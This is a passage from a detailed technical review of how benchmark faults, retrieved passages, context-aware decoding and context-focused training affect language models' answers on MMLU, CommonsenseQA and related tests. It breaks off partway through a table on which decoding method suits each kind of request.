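Some published error rates are much higher, but they cover only the questions most likely to be faulty. The AI Index reports "error rates" of 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions and up to 42% for other material, and its chart labels the same figures Precision@50. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines this kind of measure as the share of the most suspicious questions, here the top 50, that experts confirm to be invalid. The 2% therefore means one invalid question among the top 50, and the 42% means 21 among the top 50, not that nearly half of a benchmark is faulty.

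*Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) had people rate each option separately for 125 CommonsenseQA questions. On 22.4% of the questions, the official answer did not get the highest rating. When people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the official answer more than 87% of the time, so the 22.4% is not the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. GPT-4 matched the official answer 84.3% of the time overall, but only 59.3% of the time on the questions where that answer was not the top-rated one. A score in the high 80s may therefore be close to the highest a model can reach through common sense alone, although it could score higher by learning the dataset's quirks.

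If 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty and a model matches the key on a quarter of those by chance, it loses about 4.9 points to the faults, which puts the practical ceiling near 95%. The true ceiling could be higher, since Gema and colleagues found signs that models had memorised some faulty keys. By this rough estimate, V4-Pro would have about 5 points of real errors left, and Llama, which scored 65.9% in the Delta experiment, would have about 29. A method that corrected a tenth of these errors without causing new ones would add 0.5 points for V4-Pro and 2.9 points, or about 410 questions, for Llama.

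A useful method could easily show no gain on V4-Pro because of the ceiling, but the ceiling cannot explain Delta's null result on Llama. Delta's true effect on MMLU was probably no better than a gain of 0.3 points, which would correct a net 1% or so of Llama's real errors. Llama's 75.5% on CommonsenseQA was also well below human accuracy.

Llama may instead have been limited by what its weights contain. If most of its MMLU errors came from missing facts, no method that works only at answer time could have corrected them, however much room the score had to rise. But some errors may have other causes. Stanford HAI notes that step-by-step reasoning gives much better results on MMLU-Pro than direct answers, which suggests that computation at answer time can correct some multiple-choice errors without any added text.

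### Claims the two tests can support

CommonsenseQA and MMLU can show whether a method makes a model choose the right listed answer more often. A clear drop in score would mean that a method designed for use with passages harms answers to ordinary questions. An unchanged score does not rule out such harm, since a model may still choose the right answer from a list after it has become worse at producing that answer unaided.

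Neither test measures how often a model states falsehoods. Suppose two models each know 60 of the 100 answers in the earlier example. When no options are given, one model admits that it doesn't know the remaining 40 answers, while the other invents them. On the forced-choice test, both would have to guess on those 40 questions, and both could expect to score 70%.

Huang and Chen's results therefore support the claim that Delta does not noticeably improve Llama's choices among listed answers on MMLU, but they do not establish that Delta has no effect on factual hallucination when the model is given no passage. Testing that would require open-ended questions and separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Delta's TriviaQA score with greedy decoding comes closest to such a test, if the model saw no documents, but exact match scores both refusals and false answers as zero.

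## Adding context to closed-book questions

Anyone can put a useful passage before an MMLU question, which raises an objection to Huang and Chen's explanation. If such passages raise scores, context does help with MMLU questions, and it seems odd to blame the benchmark for Delta's lack of benefit.

Delta and CAD give little benefit on closed-book benchmarks because the prompts lack supporting passages, not because of the questions themselves. Adding passages turns MMLU into an open-book test, so a gain there would not show that either method can help on the closed-book version. It would, however, help show what the model was missing. If passages fix many errors that Delta did not, the model needed more text rather than a stronger influence from the text it already had.

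### Ten passages per question

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, added passages to MMLU questions. They built CompactDS, a searchable collection of 639 million documents with about 380 billion words. It includes Wikipedia, books, teaching material, academic papers, mathematics, computer code and question-and-answer forums. The largest part is web pages, which they filtered for quality and educational value, keeping only about a fifth. They split the documents into 1.85 billion passages of 256 words.

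To search the collection, a neural network called an encoder converts the question and every passage into vectors. The inner product of the question's vector and a passage's vector measures how well they match. Storing all the passage vectors at full precision would take more than 5 terabytes of memory, so Lyu and colleagues search in two stages. The first stage uses compressed vectors that fit into 456 gigabytes and quickly finds 1,000 candidates, with some errors. The second stage rescores only those candidates with uncompressed vectors from a larger encoder.

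The ten best passages go at the start of the prompt, with the most relevant one last. Five solved examples and the question follow. The model answers with no change to its weights or decoding.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy rose from 68.9% to 75.3% across all MMLU subjects, from 60.2% to 66.8% in science and mathematics, and from 72.0% to 77.9% in the humanities. Lyu and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, so the overall gain is about 365 more correct answers out of 5,700.

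Delta had no benefit on this model. The other differences between the two experiments seem unlikely to explain why one found a gain of 6 points and the other found none, since each compares the model with its own baseline. Huang and Chen compressed the weights to about 4 bits and ran the whole test, and they may also have used different prompts, which would help explain why their baseline was 3 points lower.

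### Copied test questions

A search through 380 billion words might find the MMLU questions themselves, since they came from public websites. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) found 14.1% of the questions in the mostly open datasets they used for training and retrieval.

Lyu and colleagues removed every paragraph whose Jaccard similarity to a test question was above 70%. They calculated this similarity as the number of 13-word sequences that the two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. The rule removes a bare copy of a question but can miss one inside a longer paragraph. A 30-word question contains 18 such sequences, and a 200-word paragraph contains 188. If the paragraph quotes the whole question, the similarity is 18/188, or just under 10%, so the paragraph stays in the collection.

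When Lyu and colleagues used Google Search in place of CompactDS, the search results raised Llama's MMLU accuracy from 68.9% to 73.1%. With a stricter filter that removed every paragraph sharing even one 13-word sequence with the question, accuracy was 70.5%. The filter eliminated more than half of the apparent gain, although it may also have removed some legitimately useful paragraphs.

The best evidence that retrieval gains on MMLU are mostly real comes from Fang and colleagues. They removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with the MMLU test set, and their models still gained nearly as much from retrieval. They used other models and a somewhat different document collection, so copied questions could still account for part of the CompactDS gain.

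### Passages from the model's own training data

Fang and colleagues trained five models of different sizes and then let each one search the datasets it had trained on. The table gives MMLU accuracy and the net share of errors that retrieval removed.

| Parameters | Without passages | With passages | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% |
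| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% |

Larger models gain fewer points, but the share of errors removed hardly changes. The share was similar for Llama 3.1 8B in the CompactDS experiment, at about 21%. The pattern may not hold for models that score above 90%, because faulty questions account for much of their remaining error.

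The smaller models had seen only part of these datasets in training, so some passages were new to them. To allow for this, Fang and colleagues also limited the search to a random sample about as large as the text each model had trained on. On MMLU, this worked about as well as searching the full datasets.

A model may fail to produce a fact that was in its training text. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested this in *NanoKnow* with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining text is public. They searched that text for the answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and found 66% of them. A model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered only 19.6% of the questions whose answers were in the text. When the prompt included about 200 words of the training text surrounding the answer, the score rose to 46.8%.

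A gain from passages therefore doesn't show whether the fact was missing from the weights or just hard to recall. A passage can fix either problem, but contrastive decoding could at best fix the second. In *NanoKnow*, the larger models recalled answers more easily when those answers appeared in more training documents. The difference was smaller, but still present, when the prompt included the passage.

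### Which subjects gain

The effect of adding passages varies less between subjects than one might expect, given that some subjects depend more on memorised facts than others. The table compares Lyu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with those of Fang and colleagues, who had the same model reason step by step before answering.

| MMLU category | Lyu and colleagues | Gain | Fang and colleagues | Gain |
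|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 60.2 → 66.8 | 6.6 | 67.3 → 73.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanities | 72.0 → 77.9 | 5.9 | 71.5 → 76.3 | 4.8 |
| Social sciences | 78.7 → 83.2 | 4.5 | 76.6 → 83.4 | 6.8 |
| Other | 68.9 → 77.0 | 8.1 | 73.0 → 79.2 | 6.2 |
| All | 68.9 → 75.3 | 6.4 | 71.6 → 77.7 | 6.1 |

"Other" includes medicine, business and general knowledge. Fang and colleagues obtained their figures with a reranker, a second model that puts the retrieved passages into a better order. Their headline result of 82.1% is higher because they also took majority votes over repeated answers, which raised accuracy to 75.3% even without passages.

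Fang and colleagues report gains by subject for their 6.4-billion-parameter model. Medical genetics gained most, with 21.1 points, and world religions, philosophy and international law each gained 17 or more. But high school physics and college physics also gained nearly 17 points each. Many MMLU subjects have only 100 to 200 test questions, so the exact order means little.

Physics questions can benefit because a passage may supply a method as well as a fact. Lyu and colleagues give an example from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It asks what fraction of the hydrogen atoms in the atmosphere of Sirius are in their second excited state. Their search found a worked solution to nearly the same problem, but for the first excited state. This kind of help depends on finding a close match. When Fang and colleagues limited the search to the smaller sample of text, the gain in high school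 physics fell from 16.9 points to 5.7, while the gain in world religions stayed above 18.

Larger models gain less where they already do well. With CompactDS, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 74.7% to 78.6% in science and mathematics and from 81.0% to 85.7% in the "Other" category, but its social science score fell from 90.0% to 89.8%.

### Why earlier studies found little

Before 2025, researchers generally thought that retrieval did little for tests like MMLU. Lyu and colleagues attribute the weak results to the collections that earlier studies searched, many of which contained only Wikipedia. In their tests with three passages per question, a standard Wikipedia collection raised Llama's MMLU accuracy by roughly 2 points. Teaching material alone raised it by nearly 4 points, and all the sources together by about 5. An earlier web-scale collection, MassiveDS, had also raised MMLU scores, but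 searching it quickly required more than 12 terabytes of memory.

Poor search was another obstacle. Developers typically train encoders on short factual questions whose answers appear in passages with similar wording. An exam question about a patient's symptoms may share few words with the passage that explains the disease. In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had a language model write difficult questions from educational documents, along with decoy passages that looked relevant but did not help. They then trained an encoder on these examples.

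They then compared encoders on MMLU with the same collection, a filtered version of MassiveDS, and the same Llama model:

| Encoder | MMLU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 71.1% | – |
| Contriever | 72.0% | 0.9 |
| GRIT-7B | 74.1% | 3.0 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 75.0% | 3.9 |

Having Llama rewrite the questions into longer search queries raised the ReasonIR score to 75.6%. (The paper's headline gain of 6.4% is relative, and refers to this rise from 71.1% to 75.6%.)

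Retrieval with Contriever barely helped on this collection, so a test with no other retriever would have understated how much retrieval can help. But the first stage of the CompactDS search also uses Contriever, and with ten passages that stage alone raised accuracy to 75.2%, almost as high as with both stages. A good collection can apparently make up for a plain encoder, at least on MMLU.

### Commonsense knowledge

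It is less obvious what text to add to CommonsenseQA questions. An encyclopedia article about rivers will cover their sources, lengths and tributaries, but is unlikely to mention that a waterfall can fill a cup held upright. People rarely write such things down because everyone knows them.

To train an encoder for factual questions, developers often treat any Wikipedia passage that contains the answer as a good match. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning* that this rule often fails for commonsense tasks, most clearly when the answer is "true" or "false". They trained their encoder partly on explanations that people had written for CommonsenseQA answers, such as "People go to a church to pray".

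They also checked how often each search method found the right explanation among its top five results. Their encoder found it for 61.7% of CommonsenseQA questions and simple word matching for 46.3%, but an encoder trained on Wikipedia found it for only 4.4%. The 4.4% measures how badly that encoder transfers to commonsense statements, not how much Wikipedia passages themselves would help.

Yu and colleagues' system, RACo, searches 20 million short statements from commonsense databases, the training sets of other benchmarks and the web. It raised T5-large's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 70.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy was 74.1% when the system searched by word matching instead of with its trained encoder, so most of the gain came from having suitable text to search.

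A year earlier, *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had reported a larger gain. Its system, KEAR, adds three kinds of text to each question and option: a relation from ConceptNet, dictionary definitions, and similar training questions with their answers. Together, they raised the accuracy of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 83.8% to 90.8% on the development set. Used alone, the ConceptNet relations and the training questions each raised it to 86.4%, while the definitions added only 0.2 points. A combination of several models scored 89.4% on the test set, just above the human score of 88.9%.

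Some of this gain may reflect how CommonsenseQA was made. Four of a question's five options are linked to its subject in ConceptNet, and the fifth is a wrong option that the question writer made up. KEAR looks up the ConceptNet link between the subject and each option. An option with no direct link is probably the invented one, and a model trained on thousands of such questions could learn to reject it without any common sense. Ruling out one option raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. The retrieved training questions could similarly teach the model patterns specific to the dataset. This might help explain a score above about 87%, the rate at which people's majority choice matched the official answers in Palta and colleagues' sample.

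Both systems also relied on small models trained for the task. Their results show that added text can improve CommonsenseQA scores, but they do not reliably predict how much Llama 3.1 or a frontier model would gain.

### Context the model writes itself

A model can also produce its own context by writing related facts before it answers. Those facts become part of the text it uses to compute the next token. The setting is still closed-book, since everything the model writes comes from the question and its weights.

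*Thinking to Recall* tested whether such facts help by themselves. The researchers took the reasoning Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced for simple factual questions and extracted a short list of the facts it mentioned. They deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. Then they switched off the model's reasoning and put the list into the prompt. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured as the chance that at least one of several sampled answers is right.

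Another test replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and things. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation seems to help. But no amount of filler matched real reasoning, which suggests that the recalled facts help too.

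Models do not always use this ability fully. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions, even though this open OpenAI model already reasons before answering. The same phrase did not help on a mathematics test, possibly because the developers had trained the models extensively to reason about mathematics.

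The evidence for step-by-step reasoning is weaker on the two benchmarks in the Delta experiment. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared direct answers with step-by-step ones for 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning made little or no difference on CommonsenseQA. It helped on MMLU, but up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. They conclude that reasoning helps mainly with calculation and formal logic, where the model has to carry out steps and keep track of the results. The question about filling a cup at a river doesn't require steps of this kind.

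These findings may differ because Sprague and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, mostly on multiple-choice questions, whereas *Thinking to Recall* used newer models with built-in reasoning and gave them no answer options. Answer options may provide some of the same help as recalled facts, since Calderon and colleagues found that providing options removed the extra difficulty of recalling a fact in reverse. Newer models may also have learned to retrieve stored facts better. Neither Sprague and colleagues nor *Thinking to Recall* tested a recent reasoning model on MMLU or CommonsenseQA, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes.

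Retrieval still seems to help when a model reasons before answering. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, Llama gained 6.1 points from passages when it reasoned first, close to the 6.4 points it gained when it answered directly in Lyu and colleagues' experiment.

When a model writes its own context, it may invent facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each fact in the reasoning in a separate call, with access to a search engine. Reasoning that contained an invented fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. Applying CAD with the self-written facts as the context would amplify the effects of true and invented facts alike.

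### Would CAD add anything to retrieved passages?

Once the prompt contains retrieved passages, CAD's contrast is no longer zero. Lyu and colleagues did not combine their passages with CAD, so their gains come from adding passages under normal decoding. CAD's additional effect can only be estimated from its formula and related results.

CAD changes answers under the same condition as Delta, except that its weakened run lacks the passages instead of seeing a masked prompt. If option A leads option B by *d* logits with the passages and by *m* without them, B overtakes A when

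$$d < \frac{a}{1+a}\,m$$

B wins if the passages cut A's lead to less than half its original size when *a* = 1, or to less than a third when *a* = 0.5.

In an invented example using the chromosome question, a model without passages scores 23 above the right answer, 46, by 2.0 logits. A passage about human cells reduces the lead to 0.6. Normal decoding still gives 23, but CAD with *a* = 1 gives an adjusted lead of 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 and switches to 46. If the model had instead scored 46 higher by 2.0 logits, and a passage that repeated "23 pairs" had reduced that lead to 0.6, the same calculation would have made CAD switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

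CAD therefore helps only if the passages' partial shifts are towards the right answer often enough. A fairly accurate model has more right answers that CAD could spoil than wrong ones it could fix. With CompactDS, Llama got about 75 questions in 100 right. If CAD corrected one in ten of the 25 errors, spoiling one in thirty of the right answers would cancel the gain.

Fang and colleagues' results give some reason to expect added context to help more often than it hurts. Adding passages changed 28.1% of MMLU answers. If that figure refers to their smallest model, whose accuracy rose by 11.9 points, then at most about 8% of all answers went from right to wrong, and the passages fixed at least 2.5 times as many errors as they created. Shifts too small to change the answer may have been similarly helpful on average. But that model got half of the questions wrong without the passages, so it had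 more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to lose than Llama.

Fang and colleagues suspect that where retrieval fails to help, the model makes little use of the passages, and they suggest changing the model's attention to them. CAD would be one way to give the passages more influence. Their evidence that the model neglects the passages is thin. Adding passages changed fewer answers than switching to a model twice the size, which changed 39.7%. But an unchanged answer could also mean that the passage confirmed the model's original answer, or that the search found nothing useful.

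An upper limit on what better use of passages could achieve comes from Lyu and colleagues. For each question, they had the model score 100 retrieved passages by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer:

$$\mathrm{score}(p) = P(\text{right answer} \mid p, q) - P(\text{right answer} \mid q)$$

With the three best passages in the prompt, Llama's accuracy reached 77.3% in science and mathematics and 93.7% in the social sciences, higher than the 70-billion-parameter model achieved without passages. These scores probably overstate how much useful information the passages contain, because among 100 passages a few will push the model towards the right letter by chance, and the method picks those.

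The score is close to the quantity that CAD amplifies, since both compare the model's output with and without the passage. But Lyu and colleagues used the answer key to keep only the passages that moved the model toward the correct answer. CAD doesn't use an answer key, so its benefit on MMLU would depend on how good the search is. The NQ-Open results suggest a small effect, since DeCoRe added only about one point there even with a passage in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues have released CompactDS and its search code, so a direct test would be straightforward: run CAD at several values of *a* on the same passages and count the answers it corrects and the ones it makes wrong.

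## What training for context use does to closed-book answers

CAD leaves closed-book answers unchanged, and a user can switch it off. Training a model to rely on passages changes the weights it uses for every request, including those without a passage. The trained model can therefore do worse than the original on a test like MMLU.

### Fine-tuning with relevant and irrelevant text

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) measured this effect on five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained the models on MMLU-Pro questions in health, economics, law and psychology, one subject at a time, and kept a fifth of the questions for testing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (an *adapter*) and leaves the original weights unchanged.

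Every training question came with eight "documents", each a single sentence written by a Google model. In one version, all eight supported the right answer. In another, all eight were about a different subject, so law questions, for example, came with sentences about health. A third version used four of each.

The table gives average accuracy on the test questions. In each cell, the first figure is for training with eight irrelevant sentences and the second for training with eight relevant ones.

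| Parameters | No context | Supporting context | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| 8 billion | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with relevant sentences lowered scores by 1.7 to 6.3 points when the test supplied no context. The trend was statistically significant at every model size except 8 billion parameters. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 615 questions, so a five-point drop is about 31 questions. For the largest model, the loss without context was bigger than the gain with it, so training with relevant sentences would be the better choice only if at least about 64% of requests came with supporting text.

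For some models, most of the drop is a missed improvement rather than a decline from their original score. Before this training, the 0.6-billion and 4-billion models scored 23.4% and 50.0% without context. Training with relevant sentences left both within a point of those scores, while training with irrelevant ones raised them by 5.2 and 4.4 points. The 14-billion model, however, fell from 63.5% to 58.4%.

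The change in format between training and testing does not explain the drop. To test whether the models had simply learned to expect eight sentences before each question, Uzunoglu and colleagues put eight irrelevant sentences before the test questions. The models trained on relevant sentences did no better with these than with no sentences.

They conclude that these models stored less of what they needed in their weights. But the test questions were new to both versions, so neither could have memorised the answers. A difference in what the two versions practised would explain the results about as well. Training with relevant sentences gives a model practice at reading, while training with irrelevant ones gives it practice at recalling what it already knows.

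### Longer windows in pretraining

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters from scratch, each on 10 billion tokens of long books from Project Gutenberg. Models of the same size differed only in their *context window*, the amount of text a model can process at once, which ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

On 11 closed-book multiple-choice tests, including CommonsenseQA, average accuracy rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens and then declined. The turning point was statistically significant at all four sizes. The paper plots these accuracies without listing them, so the exact decline is hard to determine.

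As a control, the researchers filled the context windows of the two smallest models with unrelated 512-token chunks from different books. The models' error in predicting text then stayed nearly flat as the window grew, whereas with continuous books it had fallen and then risen. Window length alone therefore does not explain the fall and rise.

The control does not rule out the possibility that the long-window models were poor at short prompts in general, regardless of what facts they had stored. The multiple-choice questions average only 65 tokens, and a model trained with a long window rarely has to predict from so little text. With a 2,048-token window, a quarter of all predictions have fewer than 512 tokens before them, compared with one in 64 with a 32,768-token window. Training on chunks from different books gives the model more practice at predicting from little text, because nothing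 before the current chunk is useful.

The models are also very small. The largest has less than a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, and a model trained only on a few billion tokens of old books will have learned little of what the tests cover. This experiment doesn't show where the peak would be for a frontier model, or whether there would be one.

Some evidence comes from larger models released in both short-window and long-window versions. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared such versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3, at sizes from 3.8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 24 comparisons, including on MMLU, and the long-window version was significantly worse in 20. But the long-window versions had also gone through extra training stages, any part of which could have caused the difference.

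### What the theory proves

Uzunoglu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a longer window might lead a model to store less. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about the source of the text that the weights must hold for the average error to be no more than $\rho$, when the model sees $k$ tokens of context. For any longer context $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$$

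A model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and do exactly what the model with the shorter context does, so it never needs more information in its weights and may need less. For example, if the hero's birthplace, Lyon, appears in a novel's first chapter, a model that still has that chapter in its context does not have to store the fact to predict "Lyon" two chapters later.

The theorem shows that the weights *can* hold less, but not that training will produce such weights. A model that stored everything and also used its context well would satisfy the inequality too.

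An experiment with artificial tasks suggests that the result depends on what is easiest to learn. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models on four kinds of rule, with solved examples in the prompt. More examples in training made the models more dependent on the examples at test time for operations on strings of bits and letters, but hardly did so for a simple cipher and did not for digit-by-digit arithmetic. The dependence appeared only in tasks where more examples also made the training gradients smaller, which they take as a sign that using the examples was simpler than learning the rule.

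### Instruction tuning with and without passages

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, studied a more typical kind of training. They tuned two versions of each of three base models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 29,000 instructions and responses. Only one version's training data also included relevant passages. For both versions, the training loss covered only the response.

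On 11 tests that supply a passage, the version trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average than the version trained without them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. When the researchers withheld the passages, the version trained with them did worse than the other.

Lee and colleagues show that drop only in a chart, but another of their results suggests its size. They repeated the experiment with LoRA and tried sending each question to whichever version suited it. This averaged 54.5%, against 52.9% for the passage-trained version alone. Both arrangements use the same model when there is a passage, so the whole difference comes from questions without one. If those made up half of the test, the passage-trained version was about 3 points worse on them. (This is a rough estimate, because the same arithmetic implies a larger gain with passages than the paper reports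 for these versions elsewhere.)

Training with passages did no harm on seven general tests, most of them closed-book multiple-choice tests of common sense or science. The passage-trained Llama averaged 68.4% and the other version 68.2%. A test like CommonsenseQA could therefore easily fail to show the closed-book loss.

The researchers also tuned models on false facts to see how each kind of training affects stored knowledge. The version trained with passages learned fewer of the false facts and kept more of what it already knew than the version trained without them. An earlier version of the paper, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), had suggested that training with passages makes a model gradually forget. The later experiment better fits the idea that such a model learns less from its training, much like the smaller Qwen3 models.

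Lee and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Mixing the data.** They varied the share of examples with passages while keeping the total fixed. A half-and-half mix gave the best balance, with only a slight loss on questions without passages.
- **Keeping two models.** Sending each question to the suitable model averaged 56.7%, against 55.6% for a single model trained on mixed data. The pair has twice as many weights, so the comparison slightly flatters it.
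- **Training on the passage too.** Here the model also learned to predict the passage's own words. This preserved more closed-book knowledge, but Llama's average with passages fell from 61.5% to 55.9%, below that of the version trained without any.

### ParamMute

*ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to suppress stored knowledge directly. It shuts off eight of the 32 feed-forward blocks in Llama 3 8B Instruct, because researchers usually credit feed-forward blocks with storing facts. It then trains a LoRA adapter to make the model rely on the passages it is given.

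To choose which blocks to shut off, they asked the model questions without a passage and kept those it answered consistently. Some of its answers agreed with the passage that came with the question, and others contradicted it. They shut off the eight blocks, in the middle and later layers, whose activity rose most for questions where the answer contradicted the passage.

When the prompt included a correct passage that contradicted the model's own answer, ParamMute raised the share of responses containing the passage's answer from 63.4% to 69.5% and lowered the share containing the model's own answer from 10.9% to 6.2%. Training the adapter without shutting off any blocks did almost as well, with shares of 69.5% and 7.0%.

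For prompts without a passage, Huang and colleagues report *perplexity* but not accuracy. Perplexity is 1 divided by the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives each token of the right answer. It was 28 for the ordinary model, 262 with the blocks shut off, and infinite for the full method, so the average probability fell from about 3.5% to 0.4%, and then to effectively zero.

These figures come from questions that the ordinary model already got wrong, so they do not show how many known facts a model would lose with ParamMute. But they suggest that shutting off the blocks does some general damage. Even with the passage in the prompt, shutting them off raised the perplexity of the right answer from 7 to 47, and only the adapter training brought it down, to 1.6.

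Part of the closed-book damage follows from the training objective. With *y* as the right answer, one term of the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y \mid c, q) + \log P(y \mid q)\bigr)$$

This term reaches zero only when the right answer is at least $e^{\gamma}$ times as probable with the passage as without it. ParamMute raises $\gamma$ from 1 to 5 during training, and $e^5$ is about 148. Since no probability can exceed 1, the model can meet the final target only by giving the right answer a probability below 0.7% when there is no passage. The term therefore penalizes a model that already knows the answer without the passage, so ParamMute's closed-book results are poor evidence that faithfulness has to reduce recall.

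### Methods for factuality can weaken the use of context

The opposite effect also occurs. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that aim to make a model state its stored knowledge more accurately. All of them work at answer time, so a user can turn them off.

The methods included DoLa and ITI, which did little to improve recall in the DeCoRe comparison. They also included TruthX, which edits the model's internal activations, and a contrastive method that subtracts the scores of a model made to hallucinate.

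To measure faithfulness, Bi and colleagues used MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions. The prompt contains false facts that the model should accept. In one example, the false facts are that Stan Lee created the wrestling show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen, so the faithful answer is German.

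The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, with ten worked examples in the MQuAKE prompts.

| Method | TruthfulQA (MC1) | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.6 | 81.3 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 66.5 |
| Hallucinating model subtracted | 46.3 | 64.9 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 67.5 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 32.7 |

Every method lowered the MQuAKE score on both models, by 12 to 19 points on the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest drop came when the smaller model reasoned step by step with TruthX, where the score fell from 82.5% to 26.5%.

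Bi and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence in stored knowledge. The evidence is strongest for TruthX, which gained most on TruthfulQA and lost most on MQuAKE. Their analysis of token probabilities also supports this explanation, since every method made the answer from the prompt less likely and the model's original answer more likely.

But DoLa and ITI lost about 14 points on MQuAKE without improving on this measure of TruthfulQA, so better factuality does not explain their losses. Some of the damage may be more general, since a model can also fail an MQuAKE question by losing track of the steps or not following the required format. The main comparison has no matching questions with true context to check for this. In Gema and colleagues' tests, DoLa did not lower Llama 3 8B's score on the simpler NQ-Swap questions.

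### Is the trade-off necessary?

The training mix seems to matter more than any fixed limit. In the Qwen3 experiment, the version trained with four relevant and four irrelevant sentences gained an average of 10.5 points with supporting context, compared with 10.6 for the version trained with eight relevant sentences. Without context, it lost an average of 2.1 points, compared with 4.5 for the other version, though it was nearly as easy to mislead. Lee and colleagues' half-and-half mix also kept most of both abilities.

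Ordinary instruction tuning often makes models rely less on context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that added context lowered performance on one dataset by 13.5 to 31.9% for three base models, but by only 4.5 to 15.3% for their tuned versions. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that tuned models resist a false claim more than base models do when the prompt states it tersely, but hardly more when a coherent passage supports it. The direction of the effect also varies between models. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), base models generally followed contradictory context at least as much as tuned ones, but the tuned Qwen3-8B followed it 18.1% more than its base version. If tuning can either increase or decrease reliance on context, the effect probably depends heavily on the content of the training data.

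Still, none of the mixtures eliminated the closed-book loss, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost more than the smaller ones, so extra capacity does not obviously solve the problem. When the number of training examples is fixed, each example that teaches a model to read a passage replaces one that exercises its recall. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Uzunoglu and colleagues tried keeping all the examples with passages and adding closed-book ones, which would show whether the loss comes from having fewer closed-book examples or from learning to use context.

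## Where to use context-dependent mitigation

The software that builds a prompt records whether it added a document, so it can switch Delta or CAD off for closed-book requests with almost no overhead. Requests with a document are harder. The passage may agree with what the model learned in training, contradict it, or be unrelated to the question, and a method that helps in one of these cases can make answers worse in another.

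### Four kinds of request

*UniKnow* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) sorts requests by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passage contains it. One of its questions is which film had "Do You Know Where You're Going To?" as its theme, and the right answer is *Mahogany*. The model may receive a passage that gives this answer, an altered passage that names *Topaz* instead, or a dictionary entry on the Turkish currency.

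If a passage contains an answer, the model should follow it, even if the answer contradicts its stored knowledge. If the passage is irrelevant, the model should answer from stored knowledge, or decline if it has none.

The advice to follow a contradicting passage is sound only when the passage is true. Kim and colleagues defend it by arguing that supplied text is usually more up to date, and they assume that every passage is true. Yet they made their conflicting passages by having a Llama model invent a different answer, so a model that follows the rule perfectly will wrongly say that the song comes from *Topaz*. A company's current price list probably deserves this trust, but an arbitrary web page does not.

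With that condition added, the choice looks roughly like this:

| What comes with the question | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| A trusted passage that contains the answer and agrees with the model | Ordinary decoding |
| A trusted passage that contradicts the model | Strengthen the passage's influence, for example with CAD |
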